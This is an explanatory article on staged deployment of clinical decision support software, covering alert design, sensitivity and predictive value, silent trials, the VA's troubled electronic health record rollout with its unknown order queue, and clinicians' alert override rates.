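# Staged deployment of AI in high-stakes institutions: lessons from clinical decision support

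## What is clinical decision support, and why deploy it in stages?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. It may warn a doctor that a new drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes, remind a nurse that a blood test is due, or estimate the chance that a patient will get worse overnight. The clinician decides what to do with the advice. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces the first computer programs of this kind to the 1970s, when they were slow to use, connected poorly with other hospital systems and often stayed within academic projects.

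Staged deployment means introducing such software in steps and deciding before each one whether to continue. A hospital might try a warning system on old records, then run it on current patients with the warnings hidden, then switch it on for one ward, and only later for everyone.

Most decision support is now built into the electronic health record (EHR), the software hospitals and clinics use to keep patient records and run much of their daily work. Clinicians see most warnings in computerized order entry, the part of the EHR where they order drugs, tests and procedures.

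### One drug order, from typing to response

A hospital drug passes through four steps, according to *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website. A clinician orders the drug, a pharmacist or technician reads and transcribes the order, the pharmacy dispenses it, and a nurse gives it to the patient. In one classic study of hospital medication errors, about 90% arose at the ordering or transcribing step, from poor handwriting, ambiguous abbreviations or gaps in the prescriber's knowledge. Computerized order entry deals with the handwriting directly, and decision support is supposed to help with the gaps in knowledge.

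Suppose a doctor wants to give gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, to a patient with a serious infection. The doctor picks the drug from a list, and the software fills in a usual dose, route and frequency. It then checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and recent laboratory results. This patient has a high level of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, so a warning appears. The doctor can cancel the order, change the dose, pick another antibiotic or continue. Continuing despite the warning is called an override, and many systems request a reason. The order then goes to the pharmacist and the nurse.

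Overriding an alert is not always a mistake. The infection may be more dangerous than the drug, and the doctor may already have planned daily blood tests. The alert may also be based on an incorrect record. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who receive, design or oversee alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One clinician described patients whose records list an opioid allergy because the drugs had made them itch. The allergy warning appears with every opioid order, and each time someone has to state that the allergy is not real.

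### Passive advice, interruptive alerts and hard stops

Passive advice appears without interrupting anyone's work. It can be a flag in the chart about a urinary catheter, a dashboard, a ready-made set of orders for a common condition, or a default setting. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study of how prescribers and administrators adapted to a state law, describes order screens that came pre-filled with three, five or seven days of opioids. A busy prescriber who accepts the pre-filled duration has followed the advice.

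An interruptive alert, such as the gentamicin warning, stops the user's work until the user responds. Often a single click is enough, and some authors call this kind of alert a soft stop. A hard stop is an interruptive alert that the user cannot dismiss without changing the order or getting outside approval, but the term is used loosely. The North Carolina study counts any alert that demands a response as a hard stop, while *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, reserves the term for alerts that block the order unless the user takes a significant step such as calling a pharmacist. The stricter definition is more useful because it distinguishes alerts that take over part of the clinician's decision from pop-ups that one click can clear.

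Interruptive alerts are common partly because the evidence for them is better and partly because they are convenient. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found randomized trials only for interruptive alerts. The studies of passive alerts all had positive results, but none was randomized. Khan and Schnipper found that interruptive alerts were among the cheapest and easiest kinds of decision support to build in the Brigham's record system, and that staff often requested them because they did not know what else was possible.

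### Rules, learned models and language models

Different kinds of software can produce any of these alerts. A rule-based system follows IF–THEN statements that people write. For example, it shows a warning if the creatinine is above a set level and the order is for gentamicin. Anyone can read the rule and work out why it fired. PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a companion primer, classifies most existing decision support as rule-based.

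A rule fails when the fact it depends on is missing from the part of the record it checks. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that prompted staff to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, which raises the risk of certain infections. The system relied on the problem list, the record's summary of diagnoses. Among patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% did not have it on their problem list, so the system could not prompt staff to vaccinate them.

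A machine-learning system learns patterns from past cases. To build a warning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, developers supply records of patients who did and did not develop it, and the training procedure adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The model usually produces a risk score, and the hospital sets the threshold above which staff receive an alert. Such a model can use combinations of signs that no expert would have thought to write down. However, clinicians often cannot tell why a score is high, and the patterns may not hold where patients, equipment or record-keeping differ from those in the training data.

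*Artificial Intelligence-Supported Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2025), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), divides AI into predictive tools, such as risk scores, and generative tools, such as language models. Language models produce text, so they can summarize a chart, suggest diagnoses or answer a doctor's question. One of the Brigham clinicians wanted a language model that could interpret events in the context of the patient's whole chart. But text is harder to grade than a flag, because a summary can be mostly right and still contain an error that someone has to check the chart to find.

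### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

The two most important measures of a system that flags patients are sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, and positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are real cases.

Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 200 have sepsis. The system flags 160 of them, along with 980 of the 9,800 patients without it. Its sensitivity is 160/200, or 80%. Its positive predictive value is 160/1,140, or about 14%, so about six in seven alerts are false. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the system might catch 190 of the 200 but also flag 2,450 of the others. Sensitivity would rise to 95%, but positive predictive value would fall to about 7%.

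Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the threshold. Suppose the first version of the same software, with the same error rates, runs on 10,000 sicker patients, of whom 2,000 have sepsis. It now flags 1,600 real cases and 800 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 67%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a figure from another hospital, or from a developer's test set with an unusual share of sick patients, will apply to its own patients.

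People within one hospital also disagree about how to balance missed cases against false alarms. Those who governed alerts at the Brigham told Khan and Schnipper that safety leaders worried most about missed cases and leaned towards more alerts. The clinicians who received the alerts accepted false alarms for critical conditions but wanted lower sensitivity for other conditions.

### The ladder of stages

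Staged deployment usually has five steps: tests on past data, a silent trial, limited live use, wider use and continued monitoring. The steps are separated by gates, which are decision points with conditions that must be met before use expands.

Authors differ on the number of steps. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery*, sort evidence into three levels, while *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* has six stages because it separates tests on a developer's own data from tests on data from other places and periods. The order of the steps is much the same everywhere, and it draws heavily on drug trials. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, worked through the analogy with drug trials stage by stage. Vasey, Nagendran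 and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, set the two sequences side by side in a guideline that 151 experts from 18 countries helped to shape.

**Tests on past data** put no patient's treatment at risk, although they use patients' private records. Because the outcomes are already recorded, developers can run many versions of a model on the same cases and discard the bad ones within days, which no later stage allows. But a model may look better on past data than it really is. In *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI for joint replacement, Yapıcı (2026) found that only 27 of 150 publications tested a finished, unchanged model on outside data.

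**A silent trial** runs the system on live data but hides its output from the people giving care, so patients' care doesn't change. In one British evaluation of a system that reads chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the output, and researchers reviewed it afterwards. A silent trial is the first chance to learn whether the system works on data as they arrive, with the gaps and odd formats that a cleaned research file lacks. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.50 is no better than chance.) The developers traced the fall partly to changes in patients' ages and in image format,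 and after corrections the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. Drug trials have no equivalent stage, as the chart by Vasey and colleagues shows, because nobody can give a patient a drug and keep it from acting.

**Limited live use** begins at go-live, when a system starts to affect real work at a site. A wrong output can now hurt patients, but only those of the participating ward or clinic. Evaluators can also learn whether staff notice the advice, understand it, trust it too much, or lose time over it. Vasey and colleagues compare this stage with phase 1 and 2 drug trials and emphasize human factors, the study of how a tool affects its users' performance. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a system that detected diabetic eye disease as accurately as specialists on stored images. In Thai clinics, it rejected photographs taken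 in poor lighting and timed out on slow internet connections, which disrupted the nurses' work. A silent trial on site might have caught the rejected photographs, but it would have missed most of the disruption because nobody would have been waiting for the result.

**Wider use** exposes many more patients to the system, including those at sites with different staff and equipment, but it also includes enough patients to measure benefit, ideally against a comparison group, and to detect rare harm. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* is about software that helps surgeons recognize anatomy during gallbladder removal. Such software is meant to prevent major bile duct injury, which is so rare that proving benefit will probably require trials across many centres and long surveillance.

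**Continued monitoring** has no end date, and every patient whose care involves the system remains exposed to its errors. Drift, a change in performance caused by changes in patients, practice, data or the model, becomes visible only over time. If performance falls far enough, the hospital can roll back by returning to an earlier stage or switching the system off.

Few systems have been documented reaching the final stage. Among 172 core publications on AI in joint replacement, Yapıcı could confirm an observed benefit to workflow or patients in eight. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of deployment studies, warns that writers often cite studies from different stages as though they supported the same claims. Writers use "validated" for both a high AUC on stored data and a fall in deaths on a ward, though these are very different findings.

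### What staging buys, and what it costs

The simplest reason to deploy in stages is to limit how many patients a fault can harm. Suppose a fault in a new system injures one patient in 2,000. A hospital should expect 20 injuries if it switches the system on for 40,000 patients, but only 0.1 in a pilot with 200. However, there is about a 90% chance that the fault injures no one in the pilot, so a clean result is weak evidence against harms this rare. The number of patients therefore has to grow in steps, and monitoring has to continue after the pilot.

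Staging also lets developers use what they learn at each step to change the next. The kidney model's developers fixed a problem in it before any doctor relied on it. If they had found the problem after a hospital-wide launch, doctors would already have made an unknown number of bad decisions using the model.

Reversibility also matters. Withdrawing a tool from one ward is fairly easy while staff still remember the old way of working. It gets harder as other procedures come to depend on the tool and committees come to feel they own it. Khan and Schnipper learned that the Brigham retired between zero and two interruptive alerts a month, out of thousands, partly because the groups that had approved an alert were reluctant to give it up. Some actions taken on a tool's advice are also harder to reverse than others. A surgeon cannot undo a cut to a duct the way a doctor can cancel a blood test,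 so the gallbladder paper calls for stronger evidence the closer an output comes to an irreversible step.

A silent trial delays any benefit, because clinicians can't act on warnings they don't see. If a warning system prevents one death per 1,000 admissions, a six-month silent trial would mean 18 preventable deaths at a hospital with 3,000 admissions a month. The evidence can also go out of date, since developers may replace the tested version before a long trial ends. How much the delay matters depends on how likely the benefit is. For AI systems, the benefit has mostly been unproven at this stage. In 2022, Vasey and colleagues found little high-quality evidence that such systems improved clinicians' performance or patients' outcomes. The case for moving quickly is much stronger for a simple rule that has already worked in similar hospitals. At the Brigham, the silent period for a new alert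 usually lasts a few weeks and sometimes a month.

### How record systems spread after 2009

In February 2009 the US Congress passed the HITECH Act as part of its economic stimulus package. The act paid hospitals and doctors more than $30 billion in all to adopt certified record systems, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* reports that, from 2015, clinicians who did not take part lost some of their federal reimbursement. To qualify for the payments, recipients had to show "meaningful use" of the software. The programme's second stage required five decision support interventions, plus working checks for drug interactions and drug allergies, according to a federal tip sheet, *Clinical Decision Support*.

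US hospitals adopted electronic health records (EHRs) very quickly. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports that 9.4% of nonfederal hospitals had an EHR in 2008 and 83.8% had one in 2015. By 2017, according to PSNet, more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had a record system with some form of decision support. That support ranged from basic to advanced, and Sutton and colleagues report that 40.2% of US hospitals had the advanced kind that year.

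So within about a decade, most American doctors were working with software that gave feedback on their decisions. The doctors usually kept the final say, the systems stored alerts and responses alongside the patient's later history, and researchers could compare one hospital with another. It is hard to think of another profession with so long a record of this kind. But the record is incomplete, because safety was not systematically evaluated once the systems were in use. Each stage of the incentive programme expanded the list of functions a hospital had to use to collect the money, without requiring evidence that the systems were safe. Federal certification examined products before installation, and the programme's evaluations after installation were never effective, according to the medication knowledge base study. Most of what is known about the results comes from hospitals and research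 groups that chose to study them.

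## What happened when hospitals switched on electronic records and order entry?

In 2003, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, a large hospital in Los Angeles, withdrew its new computerized order entry system within months of switching it on and went back to paper. Doctors had complained that ordering took longer with the system and that its warnings kept interrupting them.

Koppel and colleagues (2005) studied the medication errors that order entry made easier. They interviewed and observed staff at a US teaching hospital and surveyed its junior doctors. The ordering screen listed doses based on the sizes that the pharmacy stocked, but some doctors read the list as a guide to the usual dose. The system also spread a patient's drugs over many screens, so a doctor could start a new dose without noticing that the old one was still active. The study showed that software bought to prevent medication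 errors can create new kinds, but it relied largely on what staff reported, so it couldn't measure how many patients these hazards harmed.

Order entry still appears to prevent more medication errors than it causes. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis that excluded studies of children, pooled 16 comparisons of order entry with paper. The medication error rate with order entry was 0.46 times the rate with paper (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60). Six of the studies also counted preventable injuries from drugs, which occurred at 0.47 times the paper rate (0.31 to 0.71). But 13 of the 16 studies compared a period before the switch with a period after it. Counts of medication errors also miss some of the ways a launch can hurt people, such as when a correct prescription reaches the pharmacy an hour late.

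Results for children were mostly similar. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, a methods paper, draws on a review of 20 evaluations of electronic prescribing for children. Fifteen measured medication errors, and nine of those found statistically significant reductions. Four others found reductions and two found small increases, but these six results could have been due to chance. One evaluation found a statistically significant rise in deaths.

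### Three children's hospitals

Han and colleagues (2005) reported that deaths rose among children transferred to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, many of them very ill, after the hospital introduced order entry. Staff routines also changed along with the software. Before the switch, doctors could order drugs and tests while a child was still on the way. Afterwards they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. The hospital had also moved its drugs to a central pharmacy, and the intensive care staff had few ready-made order sets, so they built urgent orders click by click.

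Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) looked for the same effect in the intensive care unit of Seattle's children's hospital, which had bought its software from the same vendor. They compared deaths before and after the switch and found no rise. The hospital had prepared order sets for intensive care in advance. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) studied all of Stanford's children's hospital over several years, rather than only its sickest patients, and reported that deaths fell after order entry began.

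Many people conclude that preparation made the difference, which is plausible because Pittsburgh and Seattle used the same vendor and the delayed orders at Pittsburgh offer a clear mechanism. But three hospitals provide limited evidence, and they also differed in their patients, in whose deaths the researchers counted, and for how long.

All three studies also share a weakness of before-and-after designs: chance, or anything else that changed between the two periods, can produce the difference. Suppose an intensive care unit admits 500 children before go-live and 500 after it, and the true risk of death stays at 3% throughout. The expected number of deaths is 15 in each period, but chance alone could easily produce as few as 8 or as many as 23. The second group of children may also be sicker than the first, perhaps because the system went live during a bad winter for viruses.

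The length of follow-up also affects what a study measures. A study that ends a few months after go-live mostly measures the period when staff are still learning the software, so Pittsburgh's result is weak evidence about the lasting effect of order entry. It is a better guide to how the first weeks can harm patients who need urgent treatment. When a study runs for years, some of the benefit of other improvements in care gets attributed to the software, so Stanford's result is weak evidence that order entry by itself saved lives.

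### Everything at once, or unit by unit

A hospital can switch on a new system everywhere on the same day or one unit at a time. Besides the usual advantage of a staged launch, going unit by unit lets trainers and support staff concentrate on one ward at a time. But the hospital then has to run two systems for weeks or months. When a patient moves from an emergency department that uses the new system to a ward that still uses paper, someone has to transfer the orders, and an order can get lost.

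Switching everything on at once removes that boundary, but it exposes every patient to the same faults at the same time, while all the users are still new to the system.

There is little direct evidence about which approach is safer. The three mortality studies can't show this, because the hospitals differed in too many other ways. The answer probably depends on how often work crosses between units. A warning about one drug can start on a single ward without affecting anyone else, but order entry is hard to confine to one unit because it links wards, laboratories, pharmacies and clinics.

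The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) combined the two approaches. Each medical centre had its own go-live date, and the department moved from centre to centre over several years.

### The VA's first site and its missing orders

VA provides health care to more than 9 million veterans. Its old record system, VistA, has run for more than 30 years, costs a lot to maintain and exchanges records poorly with other organizations. In *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, Harris (2026) described VA's efforts to modernize its records to Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. From 2001 onwards, VA began and abandoned three attempts to modernize VistA. In 2017 it decided to buy the commercial system that the Defense Department was already installing, from Cerner, which Oracle bought in June 2022. VA originally planned to install the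 system in phases over a decade.

The first site, Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, went live on October 24, 2020. By June 2021, the new system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for care. *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the VA Office of Inspector General, explains how so many orders could go missing unnoticed.

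For example, a doctor ordering a follow-up appointment had to choose a location from a drop-down list. In the underlying software, Cerner was responsible for matching each type of order to the locations that could carry it out. But the list showed every location in the facility, whether or not it matched. If the doctor chose one that didn't match, the system accepted the signature, showed the order as successful and sent it to a holding list known as the unknown queue, which hospital staff couldn't see. The clinic that should have booked the appointment never received the request.

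Nobody had an obvious reason to suspect a problem. The doctor had signed an order that looked complete, the clinic had no request to act on, and the patient may have assumed the wait was normal. VA's safety staff later rated the risk as major, frequent and very difficult to detect.

VistA had handled the same mistake much better. According to an expert whom VA OIG consulted, it warned the doctor about an invalid order and would not accept a signature, which was in effect a hard stop. The new system gave a false confirmation instead.

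The lost orders came to light when some patients asked the radiology department about scans that no one had scheduled. On October 28, four days after go-live, a radiology technician reported the problem to Cerner's service desk, which found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. They were lost in the changeover because staff had to re-enter radiology orders from VistA into the new system by hand. Deploying the system site by site had not removed the problem of transferring orders.

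Testing can easily miss a fault like this because testers who know the software tend to pick the right location, so their orders arrive. Comparing the number of orders doctors signed with the number departments received would have revealed the queue on the first day.

### A known fault, slowly repaired

The hospital and the vendor knew about the lost orders within a week of go-live, but the repair took well over a year. At first, a Cerner employee sent the hospital a daily report, and staff cancelled and re-entered each order. Cerner finished removing the unmatched locations from the menus in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. VA staff could not produce the report themselves until March 2022.

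Even then, the queue kept filling. On June 23, 2022, the head of VA's record programme told the inspector general's staff that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The staff had checked the queue that morning and found 522 orders.

VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the lost orders for harm and identified 149 adverse events, of which they classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. VA defines "minor" as involving no injury, no extended hospital stay and no higher level of care. One of the two major events involved a homeless veteran with depression and a recent positive screen for suicide risk. A psychiatrist ordered a return visit in four weeks, but the order went into the queue. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran called a crisis line from a park, with a plan to use a razor, and was then admitted to a psychiatric unit.

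The figure of 149 could be too low or too high. The review covered only a fraction of the 11,000 orders, so it may have missed cases, and the inspector general relied on VA's harm assessments without checking them independently.

VA's deputy secretary disputed much of the report, blaming the unfulfilled orders mainly on human error, such as data entry mistakes. The deputy secretary also objected to counting the radiology orders, which made up 77% of the total, because VA did not consider them unfulfilled. VA OIG replied that staff still had to act on every one of them. The inspector general has the better argument on human error, since the menu offered choices that could not work and then confirmed them.

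The deputy secretary also wanted a comparison with the number of unfilled orders under VistA. The inspector general rejected this because VistA did not let doctors sign invalid orders. That is a good reason not to compare the queues, but patients miss follow-up under any system, and without a count from before the switch, nobody can say whether more of them missed care overall. The lack of a baseline also weakens the mortality studies. VA could have established one for missed care by counting missed appointments at Spokane before go-live.

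Cerner and VA also disagreed about who had known about the queue. Customers had described problems with it on a Cerner help forum as early as 2014, and one company leader said that all Cerner's clients had such a queue and monitored it. The inspector general found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before the system went live. Cerner later produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader denied knowing about the queue, and VA could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval.

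### Four more sites, then a halt

In February 2021 GAO recommended that VA postpone new sites until it had dealt with all critical and high-severity test findings. Later that year VA reviewed the programme and paused the rollout to work on the problems at Spokane, its first site. A safety team that visited Spokane in May 2021 identified 60 safety concerns and placed the unknown queue among the three most serious. Staff described the harm to the deputy secretary in November and to the head of the record programme in December.

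The department then went live at four more sites in 2022: Walla Walla, Washington, in March; Columbus, Ohio, in April; and Roseburg and White City, Oregon, in June. In April the head of the programme told Congress they had seen no evidence that the system had harmed any patients. In May a leader in VA's health service told the vendor that its fixes for the queue had not fully worked. By May 8 staff at three live sites had reported 1,134 patient safety events related to the new system.

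The system was also unreliable. Briefly's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) cites the inspector general's count of 360 major performance incidents (outages, severe slowdowns and faults in particular functions) at the first five sites. The inspector general blamed VA's weak controls over such incidents mainly on the wording of the original May 2018 contract. Pilots can reveal problems like this but often can't fix them, because the contract terms are already set, as VA's were before any hospital used the software.

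After the June go-lives, VA delayed further sites, and in April 2023 it halted the rollout, with veterans and clinicians still reporting that the system did not meet expectations. VA made one exception, going live in March 2024 at a North Chicago hospital it runs jointly with the Defense Department. The Defense Department finished its own rollout that month.

The five sites kept using the new system during the halt, while VA worked on it. Cedars-Sinai had been able to withdraw its system after a few months, but by the time of the halt Spokane had two and a half years of patient records in the new one. Going back would have meant another changeover, with orders moved between systems again.

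GAO reported in May 2023 that users were dissatisfied and that VA was not adequately identifying and fixing the system's problems. It made ten priority recommendations, including some that would have set conditions for further deployment. GAO recommended that VA set targets for user satisfaction, show progress towards them before any further go-live, and have an independent body assess the system in real use.

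### The restart in 2026

In December 2024, VA announced that it would restart its electronic health record rollout in 2026 at four sites in Michigan. On March 7, 2025, it added nine more sites for the same year, for a total of 13 (VA, 2025). When GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2025) appeared that December, four months before the restart, VA had not fully implemented 16 of GAO's 18 recommendations.

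Four VA hospitals in Michigan went live with the federal electronic health record on April 11, 2026 (Audacy, *Federal Electronic Health Record live at four VA hospitals in Michigan*). The second wave, in Ohio and Kentucky, followed eight weeks later (MeriTalk, 2026). The American Legion (2026) published the dates for the August and October waves. All 13 planned sites went live.

| Go-live | Sites | Total live |
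|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Spokane | 1 |
| March to June 2022 | Walla Walla, Columbus, Roseburg, White City | 5 |
| March 2024 | North Chicago | 6 |
| April 2026 | Ann Arbor, Battle Creek, Detroit, Saginaw | 10 |
| June 2026 | Cincinnati, Dayton, Chillicothe, Fort Thomas | 14 |
| August 2026 | Fort Wayne, Marion, Indianapolis | 17 |
| October 2026 | Anchorage, Cleveland | 19 |

VA switched on its new electronic health record at six sites between October 2020 and March 2024, and later at 13 sites in six months, according to GAO's November 18, 2026 testimony, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. VA plans 26 more in 2027 and aims to finish about 170 in total by 2031, which would require around 31 sites a year from 2028.

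VA's leaders say they have repaired the programme, and they credit standardization above all. In *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026), Secretary Doug Collins says that making about 90% of the product the same at every medical centre has helped the rollout, and that Anchorage and Cleveland had "no problems at all". Standardization makes sense because when every site uses the same menus and steps, a fix made at one site works at the next, and staff can learn from colleagues who have already switched.

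Other evidence supports part of this account. Harris confirmed that VA had gone live at multiple sites without critical or high-severity issues, so GAO closed its two recommendations on test findings. VA officials told GAO that the four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets. In its June notice, the American Legion described feedback from Michigan as "exceptionally positive".

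But most of this evidence comes from VA itself. VA officials say the Michigan figures indicate that the hospitals could generally serve veterans as they had before. That is worth knowing after the trouble at Spokane, but it doesn't show that care became safer or better. VA's user satisfaction survey was still unfinished in November, seven months after the Michigan go-live. As of August, VA had no plans in place for the independent assessment that GAO requested in 2023. Will (2026), in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*, concluded in September that nobody outside VA and Oracle could say how the rollout was going.

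Costs also raise doubts about how settled the system is. In August VA raised the ceiling on its contract with Oracle from $10 billion to $27 billion. In its contracting documents, it cited unexpected complexity and extensive customization for individual sites. Some of that customization may date from before the department standardized the product, but it is still an odd reason for a system that is supposed to be nearly the same everywhere. Oliverio (2026) reported in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* that auditors were still waiting for the calculations behind a $56.5 billion cost estimate.

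In *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system*, Graham (2026) reported in November that the association wanted independent safety reviews, and repairs at the sites already using the system, before it went live anywhere else. In *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, Oliverio (2026) reports more serious allegations from a former Oracle employee, who claims to have been laid off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk. These are one person's claims about a former employer and do not establish that patients were harmed. An independent safety review would be one way to test them.

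### Did each expansion follow evidence or a calendar?

VA's decisions to expand its electronic records rollout are harder to defend than its decisions to stop, which responded to evidence. It paused the rollout in 2021 because of problems at Spokane and halted it in 2023 because of complaints from five sites.

VA went ahead with the 2022 expansion against much of the available evidence. It knew that the queue had harmed patients and did not yet have a fix that reliably worked. The pause had produced some repairs, including the warning for doctors, but that warning arrived only a month before Walla Walla went live. This left little time to learn whether it worked, and the orders still in the queue that May and June showed that it had not fully solved the problem.

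VA's record in 2026 is mixed. It set a real condition, the absence of critical and high-severity issues, and appears to have met it. But it planned the number of sites in advance, raising the total from four to 13 in March 2025, 13 months before the first of them went live, so nothing learned in Michigan could have informed that decision. VA could still have cancelled or delayed later waves if Michigan had gone badly. The eight weeks between the first and second waves were long enough to notice outages or a collapse in appointments, but probably too short to detect harm like that at Spokane, where a missed order for diabetes care went uncorrected for 14 months.

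Of GAO's 18 recommendations, VA had yet to fully implement 16 in December 2025, 14 in August 2026 and 11 in November. VA made this progress during the expansion, but GAO had wanted several of the changes made beforehand. Harris warned in September that going ahead without an independent assessment raised the risk of deploying the system too early and endangering patients.

VA has reasons to hurry. The longer the rollout takes, the longer VA must pay to maintain VistA alongside its replacement, and veterans who move between regions may have records in both. Collins complained about being told to fix the programme and then, once that work had begun, to slow down. If the 2026 sites are doing as well as VA reports, a slower schedule would delay a better system at other hospitals for no benefit.

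The strength of that argument depends on results that outsiders can check, and VA has published few. It has also not shown GAO a complete schedule of the work needed to meet its dates. Congressional Democrats, in a letter that Will quotes, objected that VA had accelerated with "no assessment" of whether its staff and infrastructure could cope. VA plans to double the number of go-lives in 2027, a target it set before it had finished asking users at the 2026 sites whether the system worked for them.

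## How often are alerts overridden, and how often is the override right?

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they see. The thesis *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) includes a 2006 review of 17 papers, in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, excluding warnings of serious overdoses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, in 23 studies. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about harmful drug interactions. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

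### Why the rates differ so much

Override rates vary with the type of alert, even within one hospital. At one teaching hospital in the review by van der Sijs, doctors overrode 27% of the most serious overdose warnings but 93% of low-level interaction warnings. A hospital that switches on many low-level warnings will therefore have a higher overall rate than one that doesn't, even if doctors at both hospitals override the same share of each type.

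Some systems also produce far more alerts than others. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts over 31 months at two hospitals in Riyadh, where clinicians overrode 95.2% of them. Almost 80% of the alerts warned that the patient already had an order for the same drug. For example, prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, required combining tablets of different strengths, which could set off several duplicate warnings. There were more than 320 alerts per 100 inpatient orders and fewer than 40 per 100 outpatient orders. Yet outpatient prescribers overrode a slightly higher share of their alerts (97.8% against 93.6%), so the number of alerts alone doesn't explain the override rate.

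Changing the software can change the override rate too. The Brigham replaced its home-built record system with a commercial one in 2015 and lost years of local adjustments to its alerts. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides in the commercial system.

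Systems differ in what they count as an override. In most, the doctor has to click something, and the software records the click. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied a Seoul emergency department where warnings appeared as a line of text on the order screen and did not interrupt anyone. The researchers wrote an algorithm that counted an override when the doctor completed the order without making the relevant change. The algorithm agreed with a review of patient charts 95% of the time and found an override rate of 63.8%, but it could not distinguish doctors who had considered the warning from those who had never noticed it.

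The override rate also depends on which alerts are counted. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) studied a 793-bed teaching hospital. Becker's Hospital Review gives the study's override rate as 73.3% for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts combined. Poly and colleagues list the same study at 46.2%, probably because they included three other types of alert. That figure is the bottom of their published range, so the range depends partly on which alerts they counted.

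### What a perfect clinician would do

Even clinicians who respond correctly to every alert can have a very high override rate. Suppose clinicians enter 10,000 drug orders, of which 100 are dangerous. The system flags 90 of the dangerous orders and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. If the clinicians override only the alerts on safe orders, they override 990 of 1,080 alerts, or about 92%.

Positive predictive value = 90 ÷ (90 + 990) = 8.3%

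A clinician who judges every alert correctly changes the 90 dangerous orders and overrides the other 990 alerts, for an override rate of 91.7% (990/1,080).

A clinician who accepts one alert in 12 at random, without reading any, would also override 91.7% of them, but would stop only seven or eight of the dangerous orders.

| Clinician | Override rate | Dangerous orders stopped, out of 90 flagged | Share of overrides that were right |
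|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 91.7% | 90 | 100% |
| Obeys one alert in 12 at random | 91.7% | 7 or 8 | 91.7% |
| Overrides everything | 100% | 0 | 91.7% |

The last column is hard to interpret because when most alerts are false, most overrides will be right even if nobody reads the alerts. If a study finds that 90% of overrides were appropriate, the doctors may have been careful, or about 90% of the alerts may have been false.

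As in the sepsis example, the result depends on how common the danger is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 orders were dangerous and the software had the same error rates, the perfect clinician would override only half the alerts.

A doctor can have good reason to override a valid alert, as with the gentamicin order. In one primary care study that van der Sijs reviewed, 36.5% of alerts were false. When doctors overrode a valid alert, reviewers agreed with them 95.6% of the time. A perfect clinician's override rate can therefore exceed the share of false alerts.

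### Who decides whether an override was right?
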